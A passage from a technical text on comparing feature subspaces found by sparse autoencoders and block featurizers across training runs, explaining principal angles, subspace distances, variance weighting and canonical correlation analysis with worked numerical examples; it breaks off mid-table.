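Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on synthetic sums of known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The evidence from language models is more mixed. SASA preserved the predictions of GPT-2 small slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, scoring 98.7% against 99.6 to 99.7% on a scale where 100% means no loss. Fel and colleagues, who worked on vision models, suspect that block sparsity is not the right assumption for language.

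If the block width $b$ is smaller than the feature's dimension, the feature splits again, this time between blocks, and matching one block from each run would miss part of it. In the synthetic test, SASA needed an average of 2.1 blocks of width 8 to capture a 16-dimensional feature, but only 1.2 blocks of width 16.

Reconstruction always improves as blocks get wider, so it can't determine the best width. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The count covers which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. On the vision model DINOv3, the total was lowest at widths of 2 to 4 for the Grassmannian version and 1 to 3 for the vanilla version. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues do not treat any single width as established.

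### Grouping the latents of an existing SAE

Clustering works on existing SAEs because it needs no new kind of featurizer. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way. They computed the cosine between every pair of decoder directions, linked the pairs above a threshold, and treated each connected set of latents as one cluster. They then took the principal components of the activations reconstructed from each cluster, leaving out inputs on which none of its latents fired.

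This works because an SAE tends to cover a multi-dimensional feature with many closely spaced directions. If six latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Linking latents with a cosine of at least 0.5 therefore puts all six in one cluster, even though opposite latents have a cosine of −1. With five latents, the cosine between neighbors falls to 0.31 and none of them are linked, so two runs could cover the same circle and still produce different clusters. A chain of intermediate latents can also link unrelated features into one cluster. Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering, which divides the whole graph into a chosen number of clusters.

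Dalili and Mahdavi measured how redundant such clusters are in existing SAEs. For each cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among the latents' directions. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2.

Researchers can also group latents that fire together. This would group two perpendicular latents that serve as the coordinates of one feature, which clustering by cosine misses. It would fail on a circle where each latent covers its own arc and only one fires at a time. It could also group latents for separate features that often occur in the same text.

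### Testing whether a cluster is one feature

A cluster of similar latents might still contain several simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Dog breeds would be an example of the second case if each breed had its own direction, because a dog usually has only one breed. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers use two graded scores:

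$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, so a value near zero means the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band at right angles to some direction $v$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the paper, points spread evenly around a circle score about 0.22. Two equally common categories that never occur together, each with its own axis, score at least 0.5. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$.

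Engels and colleagues computed both scores in the planes formed by neighboring principal components, from components 1 and 2 up to components 4 and 5, and averaged them. They then ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\varepsilon)$. The weekday cluster came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the scores in another way, months fell to 105th. The tests are therefore better for drawing up a shortlist than for deciding whether a particular cluster is one feature. The tests also cover only planes, so they can miss a dependence that involves three or more coordinates at once.

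### Dividing the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, extract subspaces without using a dictionary. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activation space, then divides the rotated coordinates into consecutive groups, each of which defines a subspace.

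The method assumes that features come in sets whose members exclude one another, such as the possible identities of the previous word. Imagine that one set lies in a horizontal plane and another along the vertical axis, and that each activation adds one feature from each set. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on a few lines, and most have a close neighbor. Projected onto a plane that mixes the two sets, they spread out. Training therefore looks for the rotation that brings nearest neighbors as close as possible:

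$$\min_{R}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{j \ne n}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat{h}^{(s)}_n, \hat{h}^{(s)}_j\big) \quad\text{with}\quad R^{\top}R = I,$$

where $\hat{h}^{(s)}_n$ holds the coordinates of activation $n$ in subspace $s$ after the rotation.

A separate procedure determines the number and size of the subspaces. Training starts with many small subspaces of equal size. At regular intervals, the procedure estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merges pairs above a threshold. Merging stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

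Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on five pieces of information that GPT-2 small is known to use, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different prompt and measured how much the output changed. A Gini coefficient, which is near 1 when a single subspace accounts for most of the effect, averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE latents, and 0.21 for random ones. The comparison somewhat favors their method because they chose its settings using results from these same tests. The SAE clusters also had the higher coefficient on two of the five tests before adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance.

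This approach covers everything in a layer, and the rows of $R$ provide an orthonormal basis for each subspace. But it is coarse, because in language models the subspaces started with at least 32 dimensions, so the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small allow at most 24 of them. The weekday plane would be a small part of one subspace. The subspaces must also be perpendicular to each other, and every dimension has to belong to one of them, useful or not. In a toy model with 12 dimensions, two sets of features occupied five dimensions each, but the method returned two six-dimensional subspaces.

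### How many dimensions to keep

A block can have more directions than its feature has dimensions. In the Grassmannian version, a block of width 16 always spans 16 dimensions, even if the vectors it adds to the reconstruction vary along only three. Any comparison of decoder spans would include the other 13, which have little to do with the feature. It is safer to collect the vectors the block adds when it is active and find their principal components, which Fel and colleagues use to interpret blocks. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, give the variance along each component.

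There are several ways to turn these eigenvalues into a dimension. For a block with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, they give quite different answers:

| Measure | Formula | Result for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% variance cutoff | Smallest $p$ with $\sum_{i\le p}\lambda_i \ge 0.9\sum_i\lambda_i$ | 4 |
| Effective rank | $\exp\big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\big)$, with $q_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ | 3.36 |
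| Participation ratio | $\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$ | 2.91 |
| Stable rank of the codes | $\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$ | 2 |
| Stable rank of the covariance | $\sum_i\lambda_i^2/\lambda_1^2$ | 1.38 |

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It has two rows because its value depends on whether it is computed from the mean-centered codes or from their covariance. Stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction, whereas effective rank gives more weight to weak directions, some of which may be noise.

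This difference affects how to interpret Fel and colleagues' finding that DINOv3 concepts typically have two to four dimensions. They based it on the mean stable rank of the blocks, which levelled off near 3 even when each block had 16 dimensions available. That range describes how many directions dominate a block, and a block may use more. Measured by effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of width 16 used about 60 to 66% of their dimensions, or roughly ten, while the group-lasso blocks used about 17%, or just under three.

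The term "effective rank" also has more than one meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi use it for the smallest number of singular values of a block's reconstruction map whose squares make up at least 90% of the sum of all the squares. The nuclear-norm penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional synthetic features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still above the true dimension of one.

A feature can also need more dimensions than the quantity it represents. Fel and colleagues trained a block of width 16 on InceptionV1, an older vision model, and found that it responded to curves of every orientation. Orientation is a single angle, but as it changed, the block's contribution traced loops in several planes. Over a full turn, it went around the first loop once, the second twice and the third three times. These loops accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A comparison with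 random noise showed that the loops beyond the first were real structure, so keeping only the first plane would discard part of the feature.

Principal components also depend on whether the mean is subtracted first. Take points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 5)$ spread evenly around a circle. If the mean is subtracted, the first two components span the plane of the circle, but if it is not, the first component points along the third axis, where nothing varies. *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* (Wang, Cottrell and Wei, 2026), which compares gene activity across tissue samples, subtracts the mean so that the subspace reflects variation instead of the position of the data. Fel and colleagues' formula for reading blocks does not subtract it. Either convention can be reasonable, but both runs need to use the same one.

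### The gap below the last dimension kept

Two runs never produce exactly the same covariance matrix, because their encoders, reconstruction errors and active inputs differ slightly. How far this moves the subspace depends on the eigengap, the difference between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one dropped. Wang and colleagues state the relevant result, which follows from the Davis–Kahan theorem. If $\Sigma$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ are the two covariance matrices and each run keeps $p$ components, then for small enough differences

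$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p} \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2} \le C\,\frac{\lVert \Sigma - \tilde\Sigma \rVert_F}{\lambda_p - \lambda_{p+1}} .$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $C$ is a constant. If two planes share a line, only one principal angle can be non-zero, and it is the angle between the planes.

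Suppose run A has variances of 4, 2 and 1 along three perpendicular axes, and we keep the first two components. Run B has the same variances but also a covariance of 0.1 between the second and third axes, which tilts its plane 5.7 degrees from run A's. If the variances are 4, 1.1 and 1, the same covariance tilts the plane by 31.7 degrees. If they are 4, 1 and 1, any nonzero covariance between those two axes tilts it by 45 degrees. In the last two cases, the runs are almost the same except for which of two nearly equal directions is dropped. Keeping one component or all three would avoid the problem.

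Wang and colleagues saw the same dependence in simulated data with 30 dimensions, of which they kept three. They added noise to data with eigengaps of 0.32, 1.98 and 7.76, and the subspaces moved by similar amounts when the ratio of noise level to eigengap was the same.

The stability of the subspace depends only on the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. For example, points evenly spaced on a circle have arbitrary principal axes, but their plane is stable as long as the variances along both axes are well above the next one. A fixed cutoff, such as 90% of the variance, can fall between two nearly equal eigenvalues. It is better to use the cutoff to find a rough dimension and then move to a nearby large gap, if there is one. Researchers should fix the rule before they see how well the runs agree, since otherwise they could pick the dimension that gives the best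 match.

### Saving an orthonormal basis

The directions in a vanilla or SASA block, or in a cluster of latents, are usually not perpendicular, and using them directly gives the wrong projector. Suppose the columns of $V$ are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ lies in their plane, so the projector onto that plane would leave it unchanged, but $VV^{\top}$ sends it to $(1.64, 0.48, 0)$. Subtracting from the second column its component along the first leaves $(0, 0.6, 0)$, which is then rescaled to $(0, 1, 0)$. With $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ as its columns, $V$ has the same span as before, and $VV^{\top}$ is the projector.

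Standard software can compute an orthonormal basis with a QR or singular value decomposition, and principal components are already orthonormal. Checking that the basis matrix $V$ satisfies $V^{\top}V = I$ catches most mistakes. The number of columns $p$ should be recorded for every subspace, because unrelated subspaces overlap more when they have more dimensions. Recording all the eigenvalues as well lets other researchers check the gap between eigenvalues $p$ and $p+1$ to see whether the cutoff is stable.

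## Measuring overlap with principal angles and projection metrics

Once each run's subspace has an orthonormal basis, a few lines of code can compute the principal angles between two subspaces, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. Most scores for comparing subspaces reduce these angles to a single number, so two pairs of subspaces can tie on one score and differ widely on another.

### Principal angles

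Let run A's subspace have $p$ dimensions and run B's have $q$. Among all pairs of unit vectors with one vector in each subspace, find the pair with the smallest angle between them. That angle is the first principal angle, and the two vectors are the first principal vectors. Then repeat the search, allowing only vectors at right angles to the ones already chosen from the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In symbols, the $k$-th angle satisfies

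$$\cos\theta_k = \max_{a \in A,\; b \in B} a^{\top} b \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert a\rVert = \lVert b\rVert = 1, \quad a^{\top}a_j = b^{\top}b_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j < k .$$

This gives $r = \min(p, q)$ angles between 0 and 90 degrees, in increasing order.

There is no need to carry out the search. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, showed that the singular value decomposition (SVD) of one small matrix gives all the angles at once:

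1. Put the two orthonormal bases in the columns of $U$ (for run A) and $V$ (for run B).
2. Compute $M = U^{\top}V$, a $p \times q$ matrix. Its entries are the cosines between run A's axes and run B's.
3. Compute the SVD, $M = YCZ^{\top}$. The singular values on the diagonal of $C$ are $\cos\theta_1 \ge \dots \ge \cos\theta_r$.
4. If the principal vectors are needed, read them from the columns of $UY$ and $VZ$.

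This works because every unit vector in run A's subspace has the form $Uy$ for some unit vector $y$, and every unit vector in run B's has the form $Vz$ for some unit vector $z$. Their dot product is $y^{\top}Mz$. The largest singular value of $M$ is the largest value this product can take. Each later singular value is the largest value possible when each new vector must be at right angles to those already chosen from its own subspace.

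Rotating the axes inside either subspace changes nothing. If $Q$ and $R$ are orthogonal matrices, the new bases $UQ$ and $VR$ give

$$(UQ)^{\top}(VR) = Q^{\top}MR = (Q^{\top}Y)\,C\,(R^{\top}Z)^{\top} .$$

The right-hand side is an SVD with the same $C$, so the angles don't change. In the earlier example of two runs with the same three-dimensional subspace, $M$ had entries of 1/3 and −2/3, and no axis had a match above 0.667. All three singular values of $M$ are 1, so all three angles are zero.

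Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, point out that if a distance between subspaces of equal dimension doesn't change when we rotate the whole space, it must be a function of the principal angles. The angles therefore fully describe how the two subspaces lie relative to each other, but they don't describe the activations themselves, such as which directions vary most.

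### Small angles and nearly parallel directions

The cosine is almost flat near zero, which makes it a poor way to measure very small angles. An angle of 0.01 degrees has a cosine of about $1 - 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The sine of the same angle, 0.00017, causes no such difficulty. Björck and Golub therefore obtain the sines as the singular values of

$$G = V - U(U^{\top}V) = (I - P_A)V ,$$

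where $P_A = UU^{\top}$ is the projector onto run A's subspace. The columns of $G$ are the parts of run B's axes that lie outside that subspace. If the dimensions differ, $V$ should be the basis of the smaller subspace. The sine is flat near 90 degrees, so it makes sense to use sines for angles below 45 degrees and cosines for the rest.

Subspaces from two training runs are unlikely to match to within a hundredth of a degree, so the sine form is mostly useful for testing the code. A subspace compared with itself should give angles of zero, but with cosines alone, rounding can turn those zeros into a few hundredths of a degree or push a cosine slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined.

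Nearly parallel directions can cause much larger errors. Björck and Golub show that principal angles become more sensitive to errors in the original directions as the condition number of the matrix of directions grows. This number is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Two decoder directions 6 degrees apart have a condition number of 19, and changing their matrix by 1% of its size can tilt the plane they span by 11 degrees. Clusters of similar SAE latents are prone to this problem because their directions are close together.

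### Two pairs with the same overlap

Suppose activations have six dimensions, with coordinate axes $e_1, \dots, e_6$, and run A's subspace spans the first three. In the first pair, run B's subspace has the basis

$$e_1, \qquad 0.9\,e_2 + 0.436\,e_5, \qquad 0.2\,e_3 + 0.980\,e_6 .$$

Here $M$ is diagonal, with entries 1, 0.9 and 0.2, so the principal angles are 0, 26 and 78 degrees. In the second pair, every direction in run B's subspace makes the same angle with run A's subspace. Run B's basis vectors are $0.785\,e_i + 0.619\,e_{i+3}$ for $i = 1, 2, 3$, so all three principal angles are 38 degrees.

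| Score | Formula | Cosines 1, 0.9, 0.2 | Cosines all 0.785 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection overlap | $\frac{1}{r}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$ | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| Chordal distance | $\big(\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i\big)^{1/2}$ | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Geodesic distance | $\big(\sum_i \theta_i^2\big)^{1/2}$, in radians | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Largest angle | $\theta_r$ | 78° | 38° |
| Determinant similarity | $\prod_i \cos\theta_i = \lvert\det U^{\top}V\rvert$ | 0.18 | 0.48 |

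The first two scores don't distinguish the two pairs, although the pairs represent different situations. In the first pair, the runs share one direction exactly and a second approximately, but run A's third direction is almost absent from run B's subspace. The missing direction is the principal vector $e_3$, so a researcher could look at which texts vary along it. In the second pair, every vector in run A's subspace is 38 degrees from run B's subspace, which could happen if both runs estimated the same subspace with noise in every direction. Björck and Golub note that principal vectors need not be unique, although the angles always are. Here the three angles are equal, so any orthonormal basis of run A's subspace can serve as its principal vectors.

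Projection overlap is the average squared length of a random unit vector from one subspace after we project it onto the other (from the smaller onto the larger, if they differ in dimension). Computing it doesn't require an SVD, because $\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$ equals $\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $M$. This makes it fast enough to screen thousands of pairs of blocks.

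For subspaces of equal dimension $p$, chordal distance is $\sqrt{p(1 - \text{overlap})}$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as overlap. At a fixed overlap, however, it grows with $p$. An overlap of 0.9 corresponds to a chordal distance of 0.45 between planes and 1.26 between 16-dimensional subspaces. Wang and colleagues first define chordal distance by the formula in the table, which equals $\lVert P_A - P_B\rVert_F/\sqrt{2}$, but their method uses the same name for $\lVert P_A - P_B\rVert_F$. For the two pairs above with a distance of 1.07, the second version would give 1.52.

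Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other. It differs from chordal distance mainly at large angles. When an angle grows from 80 to 90 degrees, the squared sine used in chordal distance rises by only 0.03, while the squared angle in radians used in geodesic distance rises by 0.52. Geodesic distance therefore gives more weight to a direction in one subspace that is almost missing from the other.

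The largest angle measures how badly the worst direction fits, so it is the right score for a claim that no direction is missing. It is also the most fragile score. Suppose two runs find the same plane, but the rule for choosing the dimension adds one unrelated noise direction to each. The largest angle jumps from 0 to about 90 degrees, while the overlap falls only from 1 to about 0.67. Some papers call the sine of this angle "projection distance", which is easy to confuse with projection overlap.

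The determinant measures the volume of a unit cube from run A's subspace after we project it onto run B's. This volume is 0.18 in the first pair and 0.48 in the second. One missing direction reduces it to zero, however well the others match. Small mismatches also multiply. If every cosine is 0.95, the overlap is 0.90 in any number of dimensions, but the determinant falls from 0.86 in three dimensions to 0.44 in sixteen.

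Ye and Lim list several related distances that appear in software and papers. The Fubini–Study distance is the arccosine of the determinant similarity, and the Binet–Cauchy distance is $\sqrt{1 - \prod_i\cos^2\theta_i}$. The Martin distance also depends only on the determinant, and becomes infinite when any angle reaches 90 degrees. The Procrustes distance, $2\big(\sum_i \sin^2(\theta_i/2)\big)^{1/2}$, measures how far apart the two bases remain after the best rotation of their axes.

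### Subspaces of different dimensions

Two runs often return subspaces of different dimensions, so we need to measure separately whether the larger subspace contains the smaller and whether the two are equal. Suppose run A represents the days of the week with a two-dimensional block, while run B has a 16-dimensional block that includes the same plane. Both principal angles are zero and the projection overlap is 1, even though run B combines the plane with 14 other dimensions.

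Ye and Lim show that the angles provide a natural measure of containment. One could measure the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one. Alternatively, one could measure the distance from the larger subspace to the nearest subspace of its own dimension that contains the smaller. They prove that these two distances are equal, and that for geodesic distance both are

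$$\delta(A, B) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{r} \theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

The same holds for the other distances in their list, with the usual formula applied to the $r$ angles.

This measure does not obey the triangle inequality, because two subspaces can be farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, a plane and a line perpendicular to it are 90 degrees apart, but each is at distance zero from the three-dimensional space that contains both. An algorithm that groups subspaces by linking close pairs could therefore put unrelated features in the same group because a larger subspace contains them all.

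To measure equality instead, Ye and Lim count each unmatched dimension as an angle of 90 degrees. For chordal distance this gives

$$d(A, B) = \Big(\lvert p - q\rvert + \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2} = \Big(\max(p, q) - \lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/2} ,$$

which does obey the triangle inequality. The version for geodesic distance adds $\lvert p - q\rvert\,\pi^2/4$ inside the square root. In both versions the penalty can outweigh the geometry. A three-dimensional subspace inside a six-dimensional one has a chordal distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ from it, more than the 1.41 between two perpendicular planes. The same recipe is useless for the largest angle and the determinant, which become 90 degrees and zero whenever the dimensions differ.

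Mandolesi (2023), in *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians*, argues that any symmetric distance will have trouble here because containment is not symmetric, since a plane can contain a line but not the reverse. The paper defines a distance $d(A,B)$ that measures how far $A$ is from lying inside $B$. When $A$ has no more dimensions than $B$, the distance follows the usual formula, and otherwise it takes its maximum value. It satisfies the triangle inequality $d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$, with each distance taken in the order shown. In the example above, the step from the three-dimensional space to the plane now has the maximum distance instead of zero, so it no longer creates a shortcut.

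Combining the two directions of comparison into one number loses information. *Asymmetric Metrics on the Full Grassmannian of Subspaces of Different Dimensions* (2022) examines this for the angle whose cosine is the determinant similarity. When the dimensions differ, the larger of the two one-way angles is always 90 degrees, and their average is at least 45 degrees even if one subspace contains the other.

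### One-sided scores

The simplest one-sided scores divide the same sum by different dimensions:

$$\text{share of } A \text{ inside } B = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2}{p}, \qquad \text{share of } B \text{ inside } A = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2}{q} .$$

For the weekday plane and the 16-dimensional block, the shares are 1 and 0.125, so run B's block contains the plane, and the plane makes up only an eighth of the block's dimensions. The larger share is the projection overlap. It tends to be higher by chance when one subspace is wide, so it needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance for those dimensions.

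Gerasimov and colleagues use a different one-sided score to compare whole sets of SAE latents. Let the columns of $X_B$ be the decoder directions of a set of latents from run B. Take the SVD of the corresponding matrix from run A, keep the $k$ strongest directions, and let $P_A(k)$ be the projector onto their span. The score is

$$\mathrm{EV}_{A \to B}(k) = \frac{\lVert P_A(k)\,X_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_B\rVert_F^2} .$$

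Since decoder directions have length one, this is the average squared cosine between run B's directions and run A's subspace. The name "explained variance" can mislead because the formula doesn't use activations, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires constantly.

The score also depends on how run B's latents are distributed across the subspace they span. Suppose nine of them point along $e_1$ and one points along $e_2$. If run A's subspace is the line along $e_1$, it explains 90% of run B's directions. Run B's share inside A, computed from an orthonormal basis, would be 0.5, because A covers one of the two dimensions. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.5 describes the subspace and doesn't depend on how many latents point along each dimension.

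A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. By the Ky Fan maximum principle, which Wang and colleagues use to justify principal components, no $k$-dimensional subspace can explain more of $X_B$ than the $k$ strongest directions of $X_B$ itself. For example, if run A's 50 strongest directions explain 57% of run B's latents and run B's own 50 strongest directions explain only 60%, run A's score is close to the maximum. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore plot both the score and its maximum against $k$. The score's curve is more informative than any single point because the score reaches 1 for any pair of runs once $P_A(k)$ covers the whole space.

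### Weighting directions by their variance

All the scores so far ignore how much activations vary along each direction. To take this into account, let $\Sigma_B$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors that run B's block adds to the reconstruction. The share of their variance that falls inside run A's subspace is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_A\Sigma_B)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

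where $w_i$ is the share of run B's variance along its $i$-th principal vector. Equal weights give back the unweighted share of $B$ inside $A$.

In the first pair from the table, with cosines of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the unweighted overlap is 0.617. If run B's variance splits into 70%, 29% and 1% along the three principal vectors, the weighted score is 0.94, because run B varies little along the poorly matched third direction. With a split of 10%, 10% and 80%, the score is 0.21. The same two subspaces can look nearly identical or almost unrelated, depending on the variance split. The second pair scores 0.616 under any weighting because all its angles are equal.

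The part of a feature that matters can lie outside its highest-variance direction. In the cluster of latents where Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle, the first principal component tracked the signal's overall intensity, and the circle lay in the second and third. Two runs that agreed only on intensity could therefore get a high variance-weighted score without sharing the circle.

The problem becomes extreme when one direction dominates the whole layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten language models they tested, the first principal component carried 70 to 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is that component's share, the fraction of variance an SAE leaves unexplained splits into two parts:

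$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the fraction of variance they leave unexplained in the other components is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the fraction they leave unexplained overall, where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ was 99.89%, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

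The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between runs. If 99.9% of the variance lies along a direction that both subspaces contain, the weighted score is at least 0.999, even if they share nothing else. One remedy is to remove the dominant direction from both bases, make each orthonormal again, and recompute the angles. Delisle and Tan did something similar for single latents. In Pythia-1.4B, they matched the 50 most important latents of a TopK SAE to their closest counterparts in another run, and the mean cosine was 0.268. It fell to 0.114 after they removed the first principal component from both directions in each pair.

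Giving low-variance directions more weight can worsen overall reconstruction. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has similar variance. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the first component fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value. Which SAE is better therefore depends on how the errors are weighted. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the weighting gradually, using the training loss $e^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}e$ for a reconstruction error $e$ and activation covariance $\Sigma$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary squared error, while $\alpha = 1$ comes close to training on whitened activations. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of latents that failed to reappear in other runs, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

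Rescaling also changes the principal angles. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 makes the angle 84 degrees, and dividing it by 10 makes it 6 degrees. If one run uses activations with rescaled coordinates and the other doesn't, the angles between their subspaces are meaningless until both are back on the same scale. Multiplying every coordinate by the same nonzero number doesn't change the angles.

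### Choosing a score and reporting the angles

The score should match the claim it has to support.

| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The two runs found mostly the same directions | Projection overlap |
| Neither run missed a direction | Equal dimensions and a small largest angle |
| Run B's subspace contains run A's feature | Share of $A$ inside $B$, with both dimensions |
| The two subspaces are the same, with nothing extra | Both one-sided shares |
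| Run A's subspace accounts for what run B's block does on real text | Variance-weighted share, with and without any dominant direction |
| Several runs fall into groups of similar subspaces | Chordal or geodesic distance, with the penalty for unmatched dimensions |

Projection overlap is a good default because it is easy to compute, has a fixed range, and doesn't drop to zero when one direction fails to match. However, neither the overlap nor any threshold applied to it can distinguish the two pairs in the worked example. Reporting all the cosines makes the difference visible and takes almost no extra work. For a block of three or four dimensions, the list fits in a sentence, such as "cosines 1.00, 0.90 and 0.20; $p = q = 3$; unweighted overlap 0.617".

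Wider blocks and larger comparisons need a plot. For many matched pairs of the same dimensions, the plot can show the median and spread of the largest cosine, the second largest, and so on. A curve that stays near 1 and then drops sharply indicates a shared core with a few unmatched dimensions, while one that is moderately low from the start indicates a general tilt between the subspaces. Averaging the overlaps first would hide this difference. Counting the cosines above a fixed value, such as 0.8, gives a rough number of shared dimensions (two for the first pair in the example and none for the second), provided the researcher chooses the value before seeing the results.

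A reader also needs the formula for any named distance, the dimension used to normalise an overlap, and any centering, rescaling or removal of directions done before the comparison. Principal angles compare directions in activation space. Applying the same SVD method to the two runs' codes across a set of inputs gives canonical correlations, which can differ from the cosines of the principal angles even for the same pair of blocks.

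## Comparing codes with CCA and its variants

Principal angles in activation space show whether two blocks write along the same directions, but not whether they carry the same information about the same text. The angles are also meaningless for two networks with different coordinate systems. Comparing codes helps with both problems. Both featurizers process the same $n$ inputs, which gives an $n \times p$ matrix $X$ of run A's coordinates and an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$ of run B's coordinates. The formulas below assume that every column has mean zero.

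### Canonical correlations as principal angles

A column of $X$ lists the value of one coordinate on every input, so it is a vector with $n$ entries. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron as a vector over the inputs and a layer as the subspace its neurons span. The columns of $X$ and the columns of $Y$ likewise each span a subspace of $n$-dimensional space, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the principal angles between these two subspaces.

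The cosine of the angle between two zero-mean vectors is their correlation, so the cosines of these angles are known as canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of run A's coordinates and any weighted sum of run B's:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\, Yv) .$$

Each later canonical correlation is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with those already chosen. The computation is the same as in activation space. If the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases of the spans for runs A and B, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$.

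Multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix leaves the span of its columns unchanged, so rotating, stretching or shearing a code does not change CCA's correlations. Papers usually reduce the list of correlations to one number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives two standard choices, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation. For correlations of 1 and 0.5 these are 0.75 and 0.625, so a reader needs to know which one a paper uses.

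### The same information in different subspaces

Suppose a network stores the weekday circle twice in a four-dimensional activation, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in the first two coordinates and again in the last two. Run A's block covers the first plane and run B's covers the second. Both principal angles in activation space are then 90 degrees and the projection overlap is 0, but both canonical correlations are 1.

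The blocks carry the same information, so the CCA result is correct, but it doesn't show that the runs found the same subspace. Blocks can have perfect canonical correlations without representing the same thing. For example, this could happen with a block for language and a block for country if each language in a collection of texts comes from one country. In a more varied collection, their correlations would no longer be perfect.

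Two blocks can also span the same plane but have uncorrelated codes. If run A's block fires only on news and run B's only on fiction, the principal angles between them are 0, but so are the canonical correlations, provided the days are evenly spread in both kinds of text.

Sparse codes complicate the comparison because two blocks are usually both inactive. Suppose two coordinates are active on the same 1% of tokens, where each equals 3 plus independent noise with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.90 across all tokens but 0 across the active ones, so the high value reflects only that they are active on the same tokens. Computing the correlations once on all inputs and once on those where both blocks are active separates agreement in when the blocks are active from agreement in their values.

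### Too few inputs

With few inputs, some canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data. Suppose two blocks of width 2 have these codes on four inputs:

| Input | Run A, first | Run A, second | Run B, first | Run B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
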